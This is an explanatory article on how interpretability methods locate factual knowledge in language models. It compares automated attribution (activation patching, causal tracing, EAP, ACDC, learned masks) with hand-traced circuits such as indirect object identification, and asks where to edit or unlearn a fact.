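# Automated attribution and hand-traced circuits as guides to where to intervene on a language model's knowledge

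## What does it mean to locate knowledge in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It learns many facts in training. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". This fact is stored only in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no table inside the network lists it. Locating the fact means identifying which parts of the network are responsible for the answer. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. It also matters in practice, because anyone who wants to correct or delete a fact has to decide which weights to change.

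The athlete prompt comes from a 2023 investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team deliberately chose a narrow task that offers many examples of one kind of fact, with only three possible answers.

### Components, the residual stream and circuits

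Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and the output of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself; attention heads and MLP layers read from it and add their results back in. Each result stays in the stream unless a later part of the network cancels it.

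An attention head moves information: it reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. An MLP layer (the feed-forward block of a transformer layer) processes each token position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions. With x for the streams entering the layer, h₁ to hₙ for its heads, and the normalization steps left out, these are:

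y = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

z = y + MLP(y)

and z enters the next layer.

This constrains how the model can complete the athlete prompt. It has to predict "basketball" at the last position, on the word "of", which carries no information about who the athlete is. Only attention heads can move information there from the name. Most surnames do not identify the sport by themselves, so heads must also combine "Michael" with "Jordan" at some point. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "of" into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

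A component is a part of the network that one can study or change separately, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. Some researchers count each weight matrix inside a head or MLP layer as a component. A circuit is a subset of components, and the connections or edges between them, that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. An edge links two components when one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. The number of edges grows quickly with model size. In the graphs searched in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the smallest Pythia model has 1,324 edges and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 80,581. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's output when everything outside it is replaced.

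### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a component contributes to an answer by interfering with it and measuring how the output changes. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. In this example, it is logit("basketball") − logit("baseball"). A component that favours sport words in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer this measure because it is roughly linear in the final stream. That stream is a sum of component outputs, so each component adds its own share to the logit difference. Probabilities are not linear in this way, so adding the same 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also rises when a change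 only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

An activation is what a component computes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the researcher saves the activations.
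2. In the corrupted run, it processes a matching prompt with a different answer, "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Babe Ruth prompt again, except that one component's activation comes from the clean run.

If the output moves back towards "basketball", the component carries information that distinguishes the two athletes. Dividing the recovered part of the logit difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts results on a common scale. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

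| Run (invented numbers) | Logit "basketball" | Logit "baseball" | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Jordan) | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted (Ruth) | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Patched: an early MLP layer at the last name token | 13.5 | 12.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| Patched: a late attention head writing at "of" | 14.0 | 11.5 | +2.5 | 0.75 |
| Patched: an MLP layer at "plays" | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

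The MLP layer's score, for example, is (1.0 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 0.5. The scores of the early MLP layer and the late head add up to more than 1 because the two patches overlap. Part of what the MLP layer contributes reaches the output through the head. The head scores higher, though it may only pass along the sport that other components worked out earlier.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run to see which replacements disrupt the model's output. They can also replace an activation without using a second prompt. Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally recommend using another prompt's activation.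 This lets the experimenter choose what to vary. For example, swapping Jordan for Ruth singles out the components that handle the difference between those two athletes, rather than those that handle English or the fact that the question is about sport. A patching result therefore applies only to the contrast that the experimenter built into the prompts.

Such choices can change the answer. Causal tracing, an influential form of patching, adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of swapping the athlete for another one, then restores clean activations one place at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. The effect of the MLP layers at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across the variations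 they tested, noise gave peak values two to five times higher. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it does not normally enter, though they do not call the noise result an illusion.

### What the location is for

Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer in place of a stored fact, such as "golf" for Michael Jordan's sport. *ALOE* (2026) lists the usual requirements for an edit. The model should give the new answer to the original request (efficacy) and to rewordings of it (generalization), and behave as before on everything unrelated (locality).

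Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer has or uses some knowledge, and no particular new answer has to take its place. A typical case is personal information that a model has memorized from its training data. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ask much the same of unlearning as *ALOE* asks of editing, and add that it should cost less than retraining the model from scratch on cleaned data. Steering, in the narrow sense, leaves the weights alone and alters activations while the model runs, so its effect lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. (Zhang and colleagues use the word for any intervention on a component that one has located.)

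Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested both editing and unlearning on facts about which sport athletes play, using three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one editing task they gave 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes a wrong sport, and in another they changed the sport of every player of one sport to golf. In the unlearning task they tried to remove the link between a sport and all its players without replacing it with another sport.

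Adjusting every weight in the model could achieve any of this, but one reason to change only a few components is to limit side effects. The same weights serve many purposes, so training all of them to make the model output "golf" after one name risks disturbing its other answers. Checking a very large body of unrelated knowledge during the edit would guard against this, but it takes a lot of computation. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the locate-then-edit approach as an attempt to solve this problem by finding where the model stores the fact and updating only those parameters.

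The other reason is that removal should last. Boglioni and colleagues distinguish erased knowledge from obfuscated knowledge, which the weights still contain although the model no longer produces it on the usual prompts. Suppose an edit disables the attention head that carries the sport to the token "of". The original prompt now fails, but a multiple-choice question about the same athlete might reach the sport by another route, and a little retraining might restore the original one. Guo and colleagues test for this recovery by retraining the edited model on half of the altered facts and checking whether the other half return. A change to the components that supply the sport should hold up better, but only if those components have been correctly identified. There is no obvious reason to expect either benefit from a narrow change in the wrong place.

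### Who searches, and what the search measures

Automated localization methods differ from tracing by hand in two ways, though discussions often treat these as a single difference. One difference can occur without the other.

Automated attribution and hand-traced circuits differ partly in who does the search. In automated attribution, software scores every component or edge by a fixed rule and keeps the highest-scoring ones. To trace a circuit by hand, a person patches some components, forms a hypothesis about what each one does, tests it, and repeats the process.

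The other concerns what the search measures, whoever carries it out. Guo and colleagues coined the term output tracing for any localization that scores components only by their effect on the model's final output. Google DeepMind's team looked at an intermediate step instead. They built a simple classifier from Pythia's own weights and applied it to the residual stream at the last token of the athlete's name. By layer 6, the classifier identified the right sport about 90 percent of the time, although the attention head that does most to extract the sport is in layer 16. Unlike effects on the final logits, this kind of measurement shows by which layer the sport becomes available.

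All four combinations are possible. Causal tracing, as usually practised, is an automated sweep that measures the output. A person can also work entirely from output effects, as in the first steps of most hand analyses. Software can also measure an intermediate step. The DeepMind team point out that it could loop over every attention head, build a classifier from each, and keep the one that identifies the sport most accurately. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching experiment can also measure an internal quantity, such as how strongly one head attends to a given word.

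The main comparison in *Mechanistic Unlearning* is between locations found by automated output tracing and locations the researchers derived by hand from intermediate steps. The two approaches therefore differ both in how much they rely on human judgement and in what they measure. If the hand-derived locations do better, this comparison alone can't show which difference is responsible.

### Four senses in which a component "matters"

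Even with the method settled, the claim that a component matters for Michael Jordan's sport is ambiguous. It may mean that the component is necessary, so that replacing its activation in the clean run with a corrupted one breaks the answer. It may also mean that the component is sufficient, so that restoring its clean activation in the corrupted run brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. If one component carries the first name, another carries the surname, and a third combines them into a sport, corrupting any of the three breaks the answer. Only the third can restore the answer by itself, because restoring the first name alone, for example, leaves the surname as Ruth's. If instead two heads can each deliver the sport to "of" without the other, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one does no harm, so a test of necessity would miss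 them both.

Real models contain milder versions of the second case. When researchers disable an important attention head, backup heads sometimes replace part of its effect, about 70 percent in one study. A head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would then seem to add only 0.6. A set of components can also pass the sufficiency test without being the only set that would pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task and found that circuits with different edges appeared, in their tests, to perform the same computation.

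In a third sense, locating knowledge means finding the weights that store a fact. Patching does not measure this directly, since it swaps activations, and an activation depends on everything upstream as well as on the component's own weights. The late head in the invented table could be both necessary and sufficient and still store nothing about Michael Jordan. A fact may also be stored in more than one place. The DeepMind team attributed the lookup of the sport to five successive MLP layers. For an ordinary model, there is also no independent record of where a fact is stored. Boglioni and colleagues point out that researchers cannot create one by treating an attribution method's output as correct, because any other method would then be graded only on its agreement with that one. They instead decide in advance which weights will store a fact, and then train the model accordingly.

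Finally, a component may matter because it is the best place to make a change, and the best place depends on the purpose of the change. For example, one could train a late MLP layer to write "golf" strongly enough to outweigh "basketball", while the earlier weights still supply "basketball". That might be enough to stop an assistant from giving an outdated answer, provided the edit also works for rewordings and doesn't change answers about other athletes. It would not be enough to remove a private phone number from a model that strangers can download and retrain, because the earlier weights would still supply the number.

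## How do automated methods decide which components matter?

The most direct automated method patches every component in turn and ranks them by how much the answer changes. This takes one run of the model per component, which is practical for a few hundred attention heads and MLP layers but not for individual neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Other methods estimate the same ranking from fewer runs, or search for a whole set of components instead of scoring each one separately.

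In the formulas below, L is the output measure, usually the logit difference, and a(clean) and a(corrupted) are a component's activations in the clean and corrupted runs.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing uses the same three runs as activation patching, but adds noise to the subject of the prompt instead of using a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", it adds noise to the vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Causal tracing then restores the clean activation at one token t and one layer l, and the later layers compute as usual.

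The tracing effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect(t, l) = p("Seattle" | noised subject, clean activation restored at t, l) − p("Seattle" | noised subject)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, or half of the drop. The full result is a grid with one cell for every token and layer. This prompt has nine tokens, so a model with 28 layers, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, needs 252 runs, each restoring one activation. Hase and colleagues reduce the grid to one score per layer by taking the highest value across the tokens.

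The result depends on what the software restores. Restoring the residual stream at one token also brings back everything earlier layers wrote there, while restoring an MLP layer's output brings back only that layer's contribution. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together. With a window of three, the score at layer 15 measures the combined effect of restoring layers 14, 15 and 16. Hase and colleagues use a window of ten in the Space Needle example and five in their main experiments. A peak at layer 15 with a window of ten therefore doesn't show that layer 15 matters more than its neighbours.

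Meng and colleagues found that, across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, though attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They then repeated the restoration with the MLP layers at the subject token held to their corrupted outputs. The lowest layers lost their effect and the higher ones mostly kept it, so the early states must act through the MLP layers that follow them. These results don't establish whether a layer with a high tracing effect is also a good layer to edit.

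### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Suppose one component's activation moves from its clean value towards its corrupted one. For a small move, the change in the output is close to the size of the move times the gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching assumes that this holds for the whole distance:

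estimated effect = (a(corrupted) − a(clean)) · ∂L/∂a, with the gradient taken in the clean run

An activation is a vector, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, a component with two entries might have a clean activation of (2, 1), a corrupted activation of (0, 1.5) and a gradient of (0.6, −0.4). The activation changes by (−2, 0.5), so the estimate is −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4. Corrupting this component should therefore lower the logit difference by about 1.4.

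The two sets of activations come from two forward passes, one on each prompt. The gradients come from a single backward pass, the same computation used in training. It starts from L and works back through the network, computing the gradient of L with respect to every activation along the way, because the gradients for earlier layers depend on those for later ones. Each component then requires only one multiplication of two vectors, with no further run of the model.

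Kramár and colleagues recommend using these estimates as a filter. The software ranks all components by estimated effect, then patches the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This exposes overestimates, but it misses important components whose estimates are near zero, because the software never patches them. Kramár and colleagues also expect the estimates to work better for small components, such as neurons and single heads, than for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the straight-line assumption is less likely to hold. Much of the work on factual recall studies whole MLP layers, for which ordinary patching is often practical anyway.

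### Scoring edges: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to the connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component u to component v as:

score(u → v) = | (u(corrupted) − u(clean)) · ∂L/∂(input of v) |

They average the score over many prompt pairs, sort the edges, and keep the top k as the circuit. One backward pass is still enough, even though a model has far more edges than components. The input to v is a sum of earlier components' outputs to the residual stream, so a small change to any one output changes the sum by the same amount, and all the edges into v share one gradient.

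The method fails completely with some choices of L. The KL divergence, a common measure, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If L is the KL divergence from the unmodified model's output, it is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues instead use measures such as the logit difference.

Even with a suitable measure, the scores can be poor estimates of patching effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and the scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the patching effects (R² = 0.27). The worst estimates were all for edges that start at the model's token and position vectors. As the researchers moved one of these edges towards its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then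 levelled off, so the estimate was too high.

EAP-IG reduces this dependence on the gradient at a single point. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique that averages gradients along a path. The software moves the model's input in m equal steps from the corrupted prompt's vectors to the clean ones, takes a gradient at each step, and uses the average:

score(u → v) = | (u(corrupted) − u(clean)) · (1/m) × (sum of the m gradients at the input of v) |

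With m = 1, the only gradient comes from the clean prompt, and EAP-IG is the same as EAP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested values of m from 2 to 50 on three tasks. With m = 2, the circuit for one task was unfaithful, but all larger values gave similarly high faithfulness. The researchers chose m = 5, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. EAP-IG's scores did not estimate patching effects accurately either, even though the circuits it found were faithful.

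### ACDC

Scoring each edge separately ignores how the edges interact. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, instead removes edges from the model one after another and keeps track of what is left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate the repeated patching that people do by hand:

1. Start with the full graph of components and edges, and choose a threshold τ.
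2. Go to the output, and later to each earlier component in turn, working back towards the input.
3. For each edge into that component, temporarily replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model grows by less than τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. When no edges are left to test, the restored ones form the circuit.

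Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.020. If corrupting the next edge raises the divergence to 0.023, the loop removes that edge. If corrupting the following edge then raises it to 0.050, the loop keeps that edge. The threshold limits the increase at each step but not the total, so a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 0.9 overall. Researchers usually try a range of thresholds, and a smaller τ generally leaves a larger circuit.

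The graph for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, has about 32,000 edges. ACDC kept 68 of them on a task that requires predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. ACDC's published loop tests each edge only once, so it should need about 32,000 runs on each batch of prompts, although Syed and colleagues say the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of components. They suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest, which gave better results than EAP alone on the Python task.

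ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges, because it runs each test on a model that has already lost some of them. Conmy and colleagues found one case where testing a component's incoming edges in a different order changed the result.

### Learned masks and knowledge neurons

Learned masks replace this sequence of yes-or-no tests with training. Each component gets an adjustable gate m between 0 and 1, which mixes its two activations:

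a = m × a(clean) + (1 − m) × a(corrupted)

The model's own weights stay fixed and only the gates change. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train them to minimize:

(1 − λ) × (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence from the full model, and the task loss penalizes a small gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The number of open gates changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Haider and colleagues therefore draw each gate at random from an adjustable distribution and penalize the probability that the gate is not zero. The distribution extends slightly beyond 0 and 1 before clipping, so that gates can be fully closed or fully open. After training, the circuit consists of the components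 whose gates are more likely than not to be open.

Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier version, subnetwork probing, which puts gates on components. Edge pruning instead puts gates on the connections between components. This takes much more memory, because two components that read the same stream may now receive different mixtures of earlier components' outputs, so the software has to store those outputs separately. Haider and colleagues put gates on components of several sizes, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to neurons. They report using 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than previous methods, and ran their method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

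Training may find a set of components that can produce the answer but is not the set the model normally uses. Conmy and colleagues checked for this with control networks whose weights they had reset. Subnetwork probing could still lower its loss on these networks, particularly when closed gates passed on zeros instead of corrupted activations. They take this as a sign that subnetwork probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

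Knowledge neurons, a method from Dai and colleagues, apply integrated gradients to single neurons inside MLP layers. The software raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value w, and measures at each step how fast the probability of the right answer changes:

score = w × (average gradient of the answer's probability between 0 and w)

According to Hase and colleagues, Dai's team checked the highest-scoring neurons by amplifying or suppressing them and seeing whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

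The table compares the computation required for a model with N components and E edges. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so N is 156. Scoring each component separately at every token would multiply N by the number of tokens.

| Method | Model runs for one prompt pair | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching or causal tracing | N + 2 forward | 158 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
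| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with m steps | about m forward, m backward | about 5 of each (m = 5) |
| ACDC | about E forward | about 32,000 forward |
| Learned masks | at least 1 forward and 1 backward per training step | depends on length of training |

### When the gradient misses a large effect

Attribution patching can score a component near zero even when patching it changes the answer a lot. This happens when the component feeds into a function that is flat at the clean value, which researchers call saturation.

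Attention is the most common case. A head scores each token by comparing the token's key vector with a query vector from the position that is reading. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score s changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which is flat at both ends.

A hypothetical attention head reads the athlete's sport from the last token of the name and contributes 4 times its attention weight to the logit difference. The value of s is 8 in the clean run and −2 with the corrupted key.

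| | Score s | Attention weight | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 0.9997 | 4.00 |
| Corrupted key | −2 | 0.119 | 0.48 |

Patching the key lowers the logit difference by 3.52. But the slope of the curve at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −10 × 4 × 0.000335, or about −0.013. This estimate is more than 250 times too small, so the key would rank near the bottom.

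Averaging the gradient over several points helps a lot here. Five equal steps from the corrupted score to the clean one give s = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the average slope at these points is 0.075. The estimate becomes −10 × 4 × 0.075, or −3.0, which is fairly close to the true −3.52. (EAP-IG takes its steps in the model's input, so its path through s would not be this regular.)

### When two components can do the same job

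Patching itself can also miss a component that matters, and a better estimate of patching would then miss it too. Suppose heads A and B each write 4 units in favour of "basketball", and a later layer passes on no more than 4 units in total:

logit difference = the smaller of 4 and A + B

| A | B | Logit difference | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
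| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Both heads score zero, although the model needs at least one of them to give the answer. Attribution patching also gives zero, correctly estimating the result of patching.

Other methods give different results for this pair. Causal tracing scores both heads highly because it restores activations instead of corrupting them. ACDC discards whichever head it tests first, since removing that one alone doesn't make the answer worse, and keeps the other because the answer now depends on it. A learned mask also tends to keep only one head, because closing the other's gate lowers the penalty without making the answer worse. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete as a guide to removing the fact, since the model could still produce the answer through the other head if someone disabled only the one in the circuit.

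EAP-IG moves both heads together between their corrupted and clean values. Over the first half of that path, A + B is below 4 and both gradients are 1, so each head gets some credit. This may partly explain why EAP-IG's circuits can be faithful even when its scores do not match the effects of patching.

Real language models show a partial form of this redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with activations from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers and made the fall larger.

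They traced the difference to two reactions further on in the network. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often wrote more in favour of the same answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally push the top answer's logit down, and these now pushed less. In the middle layers, where both reactions were strongest, together they made up about 70 percent of the loss. (The same figure appeared earlier for backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues measured it on whole layers.)

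Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues note that automated ablation can still detect some of a component's effect, because the compensation is usually incomplete. The ranking may still be wrong if some components have better backups than others.

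### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues made two changes to attribution patching so that it would miss fewer important components. They called the revised method AtP\*.

One handles saturated attention. When the software patches a query or key, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, the weight falls by 0.880 and each unit of weight contributes 4, so the estimate is −3.52. This matches the true effect because everything after the attention weight is linear in this example. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

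The other change, GradDrop, addresses effects that cancel. A component may directly promote the answer and also trigger a later layer that suppresses it. Suppose that corrupting the component has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.6, for a total of −0.4. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is −2.0 + 2.0 = 0, and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking.

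GradDrop runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute values of the results and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives −2.0 and the other passes give zero, so the score is 2.0 / 11, or about 0.18. This is below the true size of 0.4, but it is enough to bring the component back into the ranking. The method needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that much computation if the software reuses intermediate results.

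Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One of their prompt pairs named a city, Barcelona or Beijing, and asked for its country. On this pair, ordinary attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in the largest model, and the attention correction recovered most of them. GradDrop sharply improved the ranks of a few neurons that ordinary attribution patching had ranked far too low. It helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

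Even with both changes, the ranking can still miss important components, so the researchers added a statistical check. The software patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the runs that patch a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

All these tests use ordinary activation patching as the standard, so they don't count a component as missed by AtP\* if a backup hides its effect from patching. Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to help somewhat in such cases, since one of its backward passes blocks the layer that compensates, but they did not measure this.

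### One output, one prompt format

All of these scores are based on the model's output on prompts that share one format. For the athletes, that output would be the logit or probability of a sport after "plays the sport of". A component that the model uses only to answer multiple-choice questions about the same athletes would score zero with every method here, however accurate the calculation.

Automated methods also miss some components that are active on the prompt, depending on which output they measure. Some attention heads lower the logit of the right answer, so removing them improves the logit difference. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the logit difference on a task about identifying people in a sentence, it did not recover these heads. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

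Averaging over many prompts makes the scores steadier, but it favours components that all the prompts use. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components with a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one name, and averaging gives these little weight. This matters when the aim is to change a single fact, because a neuron that helps to store only Michael Jordan's sport may not rank high on average, while a head that extracts the sport for every athlete will.

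The selection can change even when the task stays the same. When Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the prompts' tokens were in the training data, ACDC kept different edges, and the circuits were larger for rare tokens. Repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency also gave different edges, so the researchers suggest keeping only edges that appear in most runs.

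## How do researchers trace a mechanism by hand?

Researchers who trace a mechanism by hand use the same kinds of experiments as the automated methods, but they choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. They usually start at the output and work backwards. They first find the components that directly change the answer and figure out what each one does. Then they look for what supplies those components with their input, and repeat the process.

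### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Their corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".

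Activation patching measures everything a head does, including its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to separate these routes, so they developed path patching, which changes only the signal from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver):

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver gets.
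3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual. The change in the logit difference is the effect of this path.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route that passes through them. The receiver can be an input to a later head, or the final residual stream if researchers want to measure the sender's direct effect on the logits.

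The researchers began with the final stream. Corrupting any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference. At the last token, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the stream at a name token, passed it through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that token, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Two other heads attend to the same names but lower their logits.

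The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's queries and keys set its attention weights, and its values are what it copies from the tokens it attends to. The name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to reflect much about the task. The researchers therefore path patched into the queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mostly to the second "John". When the researchers corrupted the signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so the researchers named the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

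These heads could be passing on the name "John" itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed only one of the two, and found that a simple sum fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John".

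One step earlier in the circuit, the researchers found heads that operate at the second "John". Some, which they called duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". Others, called induction heads and known from earlier work, attend to the word just after the first "John". Induction heads rely on previous token heads, which record at each position what the token before it was. Duplicate token heads and induction heads both pass the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads.

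### Completeness and minimality

The researchers disabled all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed other heads that did the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads in seven groups. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

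A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the names' logits was about as faithful, so measuring faithfulness could not establish whether a circuit was missing components. Wang and colleagues therefore added two tests. F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C works normally, M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of components K disabled.

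- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K within the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In the earlier example, either head A or head B can supply the full logit difference of 4. If the circuit contains only A, disabling A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 but leaves the model's at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit contains both heads, A still passes the minimality test, because removing A after B has been removed lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

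Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though the smallest effects were only about 1 percent of the original logit difference. Completeness is harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them. The circuit is therefore missing something that the model can use when parts of the circuit fail.

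The account led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating both should cause more errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

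### Three steps of factual recall

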